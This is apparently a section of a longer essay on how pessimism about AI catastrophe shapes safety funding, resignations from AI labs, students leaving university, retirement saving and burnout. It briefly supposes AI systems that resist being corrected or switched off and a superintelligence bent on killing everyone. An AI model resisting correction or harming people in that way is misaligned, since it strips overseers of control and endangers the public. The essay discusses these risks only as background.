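Recent funding figures suggest that technical work has not run short of money. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose head doubted the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, another technical group, obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025. Other organisations have replaced whatever MIRI stopped spending on research many times over. The grant to Resolution alone would cover MIRI's 2025 spending for 22 years.

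The complaint that funders support a narrower range of ideas is more convincing. Foundational work has fallen from two thirds of the events in the LessWrong analysis to about one in seventeen. The field has expanded so much that the amount of foundational work may still have grown, but only if the total number of events rose at least elevenfold. One fund now supports research on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. It received more than 100 applications in its first round and awarded $132,000 to eight of them. MIRI used to be one of the main organisations working on this kind of theory, but its leaders stopped concentrating on it because they had lost hope that it would succeed in time.

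Other changes that narrowed the field had no obvious connection to pessimism. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many of them to individuals, made only 20 in 2025 and then closed. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Individuals can still get money, but from funders with different preferences. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made more than 1,200 small grants, almost all in 2026.

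Dependence on a few donors may be a greater threat to variety. Besides his gift to MIRI and his support for Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz is funding $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round in 2026 and has pledged money to Lightcone Commons. These organisations use different evaluators, which gives unusual projects several chances at funding. But if he lost interest in AI safety, or decided that nothing could help, research groups and campaigns would lose money at the same time.

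Coefficient Giving says that it is currently short of staff to assess grants and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. While these shortages last, a donor who leaves out of despair is easier to replace than a researcher who does.

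## How has pessimism changed careers and private lives?

Pessimism about AI has led some students to leave university for safety research, some employees to resign from AI companies, and at least one researcher to stop saving for retirement. Most people who explained these choices publicly still think humanity can reduce the danger. Those who decided nothing would help had less reason to say so publicly, so the public cases probably understate how many people have given up.

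### Staying, or turning to advocacy

Many deeply worried people have stayed in their jobs. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also said the company was trying its best, and he kept working there.

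Coxon told the magazine *WIRED* that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Someone who believes this has a reason to work harder now and rest later. But Coxon was describing how people talked, which is weak evidence of how much they worked.

People worried about AI also kept going when events seemed to count against them. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and talk of a financial bubble in AI put those who warned of catastrophe on the defensive. A reporter who wrote about them for *MIT Technology Review* found that they felt undeterred, judging by the title of his post on the article (Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*).

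Others changed the kind of work they did. Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place, and that people could now only raise the alarm. Wong, who interviewed him, thought that he and others like him were drifting towards "a sort of fatalism". The word fits his view of technical safeguards, but he responded by campaigning. He was still campaigning in March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* presented him as someone who had kept going after most people lost interest in the subject.

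Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalled in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, which also gave him more freedom to warn the public, and started a team that forecasts how AI might develop.

### Joining the careful laboratory

Race fatalism can also lead a worried engineer to join whichever company seems most careful.

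Coxon's career shows both the appeal of this reasoning and how it can fail. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a friend urged him to stop because the work might endanger the world, but he continued. He was already worried about superintelligence, but he assumed governments would coordinate to slow its development if necessary.

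Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reported that Coxon moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned four months later. In his resignation thread, quoted in LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff knew the technology was dangerous but felt they had to build it themselves because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

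Lab staff have other reasons to stay, including a belief that nobody can make dangerous AI safe without building it. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* compares AI to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can only fully test in space.

People often defend such jobs by saying that someone else would do the work if they refused. If Anthropic could easily replace Coxon with an equally good mathematician, neither his pretraining work nor his resignation did much to change the pace of AI. The same argument applies to safety jobs, so joining a laboratory to make it safer achieves little if another good researcher would have taken the post. Coxon had his largest effect by speaking publicly, which his replacement would probably not have done.

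### Why people resigned in 2026

People who left AI companies in 2026 gave very different reasons. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, told his colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had achieved what he wanted there. Headlines quoted his remark that "the world is in peril", but he blamed a series of connected crises without singling out AI. He did not say that AI safety was hopeless, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it was to act on one's values. He planned to write, perhaps study for a degree in poetry, and work with groups and communities.

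Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertisers could use people's private confessions to manipulate them, according to Tech Digest's *AI researchers quit, warning that 'world is in peril'* (2026). Alex Turner, who popularised the worry that writing about hostile AI could make AI hostile, left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that NDTV said permitted "killer drones". Neither reason was about extinction, although someone who saw only a count of resignations might assume that both were.

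Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and later warned that "we may not survive this". In September Robert O'Callahan explained why he had left Google DeepMind, where his team was trying to make AI cheaper and faster, which he did not think was good for people at present. He accepted that nobody can be certain superintelligence would destroy humanity, but the speed of development and the risks that nobody could quantify alarmed him (The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026)).

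Coxon told *TIME* that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, according to Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected companies to cut corners under the pressure to race (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*).

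Coxon defined a doomer as someone who "thinks we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing", and said that he was definitely one. His pessimism is conditional, like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He proposed a temporary ban on making models more capable, which a fatalist would have had no reason to do.

Some supporters of faster AI development think Coxon's resignation was part of a coordinated campaign for regulation. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. A network of non-profit researchers quickly spread his message, which can explain some of its reach but not why he left. He also resigned two months before any of his company shares would have become his to keep. Giving up that money makes it more likely that he was sincere, but it is not evidence that he was right.

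### How many people left?

The Korea Daily reported that developers were resigning "in droves", but it described only the resignations of Coxon and O'Callahan. Lichtenberg counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-related resignation or mass statement from the leading companies since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of those companies' employees, including some of Anthropic's founders, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Far more employees were therefore known to have signed the letter than to have resigned over safety.

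Public attention is a poor guide to the number of resignations. Jan Leike's May 2024 resignation post, which criticised OpenAI's attitude to safety, had 6.1 million views. Sharma's had about a million in two days, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggested that anger about data centres had prepared the public for Coxon's message. He also described an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible as people hear it repeated. A cascade can spread true warnings as well as false ones, but it can also make a few departures seem like many.

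### Leaving university early

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and later left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She expected extinction in a large majority of scenarios, but became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce that risk, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*.

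*No Fate But What We Make*, a post on a personal blog, adds that Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work on deceptive AI at Redwood Research. The blogger described a "rare dropout wave" but named only Blair and Kaufman. The post also cites a survey in which half of Harvard undergraduates considered the risk of extinction from AI as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war. If that figure is right, worry alone rarely makes students leave.

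Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had belonged to the university's AI safety club, explained why a student might leave college. He said that if AI is about to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year in college takes a year from a short working life. He expected AGI in about four years, while Gary Marcus thought it extremely unlikely within five.

Students don't need to settle this disagreement before they decide whether to finish a degree. Suppose a student, Eva, has two years of her degree left, and the degree would make each year of her work 20% more useful. She thinks there is an even chance that AI will automate her work six years from now. If it doesn't, she will work until 40 years after her graduation date.

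| | AI automates her work | It does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva leaves now | 6 | 42 | 24 |
| Eva finishes her degree | 4.8 | 48 | 26.4 |

The numbers measure useful work, counting an ordinary year without a degree as 1. On these assumptions Eva should finish. But people in AI safety often think that work done before AGI arrives matters far more than work done in ordinary times. If each year in the first column counted w times as much, leaving would be better only if

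3w + 21 > 2.4w + 24, so w > 5.

A student who is less sure of her forecast needs an even larger w. Her choice also depends on whether a degree would help her in the job she wants, since Blair and Kaufman found safety jobs without finishing their degrees. If her university allows it, a leave of absence can be a good compromise, because she can return if AI progresses more slowly than she expected.

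### Retirement and refuges

Soares does not put money into his 401(k), an American retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he told Wong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar rationale, but his main reason was that he expected a world in which "everything is fully automated" by the time he could use any retirement savings.

Later accounts blurred the difference. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* attributed the decision in its headline to an assumption that AI would kill everyone, and described researchers who assumed that AI had "guaranteed the downfall of humanity". But Hendrycks's main reason was automation, and both men were leading organisations that try to prevent such a downfall.

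Giving up on saving makes financial sense only for someone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is very high. If she invests $1,000 for 30 years at 5% a year above inflation, it will grow to about $4,320. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe will prevent her from spending it, the average payoff is about $3,460, equivalent to growth of 4.2% a year, so saving is still worthwhile. At 95%, the average payoff is only $216, and she would do better to spend the money now. A safety researcher whose estimate is close to the median of the surveys should save almost as much as anyone else.

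Automation could be a reason to save less or to save more. Savings might hardly matter if machines made everything cheap and governments shared the benefits. But if AI removed most wages and nobody shared the benefits, people might depend on their investments more than they do now.

Savings decisions are also weak evidence of fatalism, because they depend on how likely catastrophe is, while decisions about work depend on how much effort can change that likelihood. Soares can consistently refuse to save for 2055 while working to make sure people are alive then.

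According to The Korea Daily, some Anthropic employees have been looking at remote properties where they could take refuge, and some have laptop stickers that read "There is no going back to normal". Its headline said tech workers were buying bunkers, but the article described only people who were looking, without naming them or saying how many there were.

It also mentioned that foundations linked to the FTX cryptocurrency exchange had discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru, but never did, to build shelters for a disaster that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. A shelter might help people survive a pandemic, including one that somebody designed with AI, but it would be of little use against a superintelligence determined to kill everyone. People who want a shelter may therefore be pessimistic about society but still hope to improve their own odds.

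### Distress and burnout

The best-documented personal harms come from first-person accounts. A reader of Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post wrote that it had brought them to tears, and asked how to live with the idea that humanity was doomed. The reader guessed that this idea was badly hurting 10% to 40% of AI researchers, while others seemed to cope well, but admitted to knowing little about researchers' mental states. The reader also argued that better support would make researchers more productive and so slightly improve humanity's chances.

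Changing jobs may not remove the distress. Coxon arranged a move from pretraining to safety research about a week before he resigned, but he said it had not lifted a persistent "feeling of impending doom". Yudkowsky has also admitted to some burnout.

A climate activist who replied to the distressed reader thought the AI safety community could learn from climate campaigners. The activist, who belonged to the group Scientist Rebellion, wrote that despair had left some members so depressed that they could not act, and that this had become a primary threat to the movement. The group responded with dedicated teams, events and training, and asked members questions such as these:

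- Which useful activities do you find most rewarding, and which could you keep doing?
- What distinguishes the actions that gave you energy from those that harmed you?
- How would your activism have to change for you to continue for another ten years?

The activist said the approach was working but gave no figures. The group had also found that people do not need optimism to have the kind of hope that makes them act, which agrees with Rioux's account.

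People who expect AGI in two or three years may think that planning ten years ahead is pointless and that they can rest afterwards. But overwork can be a mistake even over two years. Someone who works 60 hours a week for a year and is then too ill to work for a year does 3,120 hours, compared with 4,160 for someone who works 40 hours a week throughout.

Distress may not result from pessimism about AI. AE Studio's personality scores, described earlier, cannot show whether the work makes people anxious or attracts people who are already anxious.

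### Does pessimism drive people out or draw them in?

In the public cases, pessimism helped draw Blair and Kaufman into safety work and drove Coxon and O'Callahan out of jobs that made AI more capable. People who leave a laboratory may also stay in the field, as Benton did by moving to METR.

The people missing from the record matter more. A researcher who moves to a bank because she thinks everyone is doomed will rarely write about it publicly, and a student who finds the subject too frightening may never apply for a job in the field. Even public statements may be incomplete. Sharma wrote two internal documents that gave more detail about the pressures at Anthropic, but confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them.

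Surveying people who are still in the field cannot measure how many left because of fatalism. Suppose 100 people join the field, and 20 of them decide that nothing will help and leave. A survey of the remaining 80 would find no fatalists, just as it would if nobody had despaired.

No study has followed a group of people from before they entered the field until after some of them left. Such a study would need to record each person's p(doom) at the start and, separately, whether they thought their own work, or anyone's, could change it. Researchers would contact everyone each year, including those who had left, and ask about their jobs, pay, health and reasons for any move. If people with a high p(doom) left only when they also thought effort was useless, fatalism would be the more likely cause. If people with a high p(doom) left at the same rate as everyone else, pessimism would probably not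 be causing them to leave.

A training course with more suitable applicants than places could provide stronger evidence by choosing among them at random. Its organisers could follow those accepted and those turned away for several years, and compare how many entered AI safety, how many stayed, and how their mental health changed. This would show how the course affected people's careers and wellbeing, but it would not separate the effect of its warnings from that of the skills and contacts it gave them.
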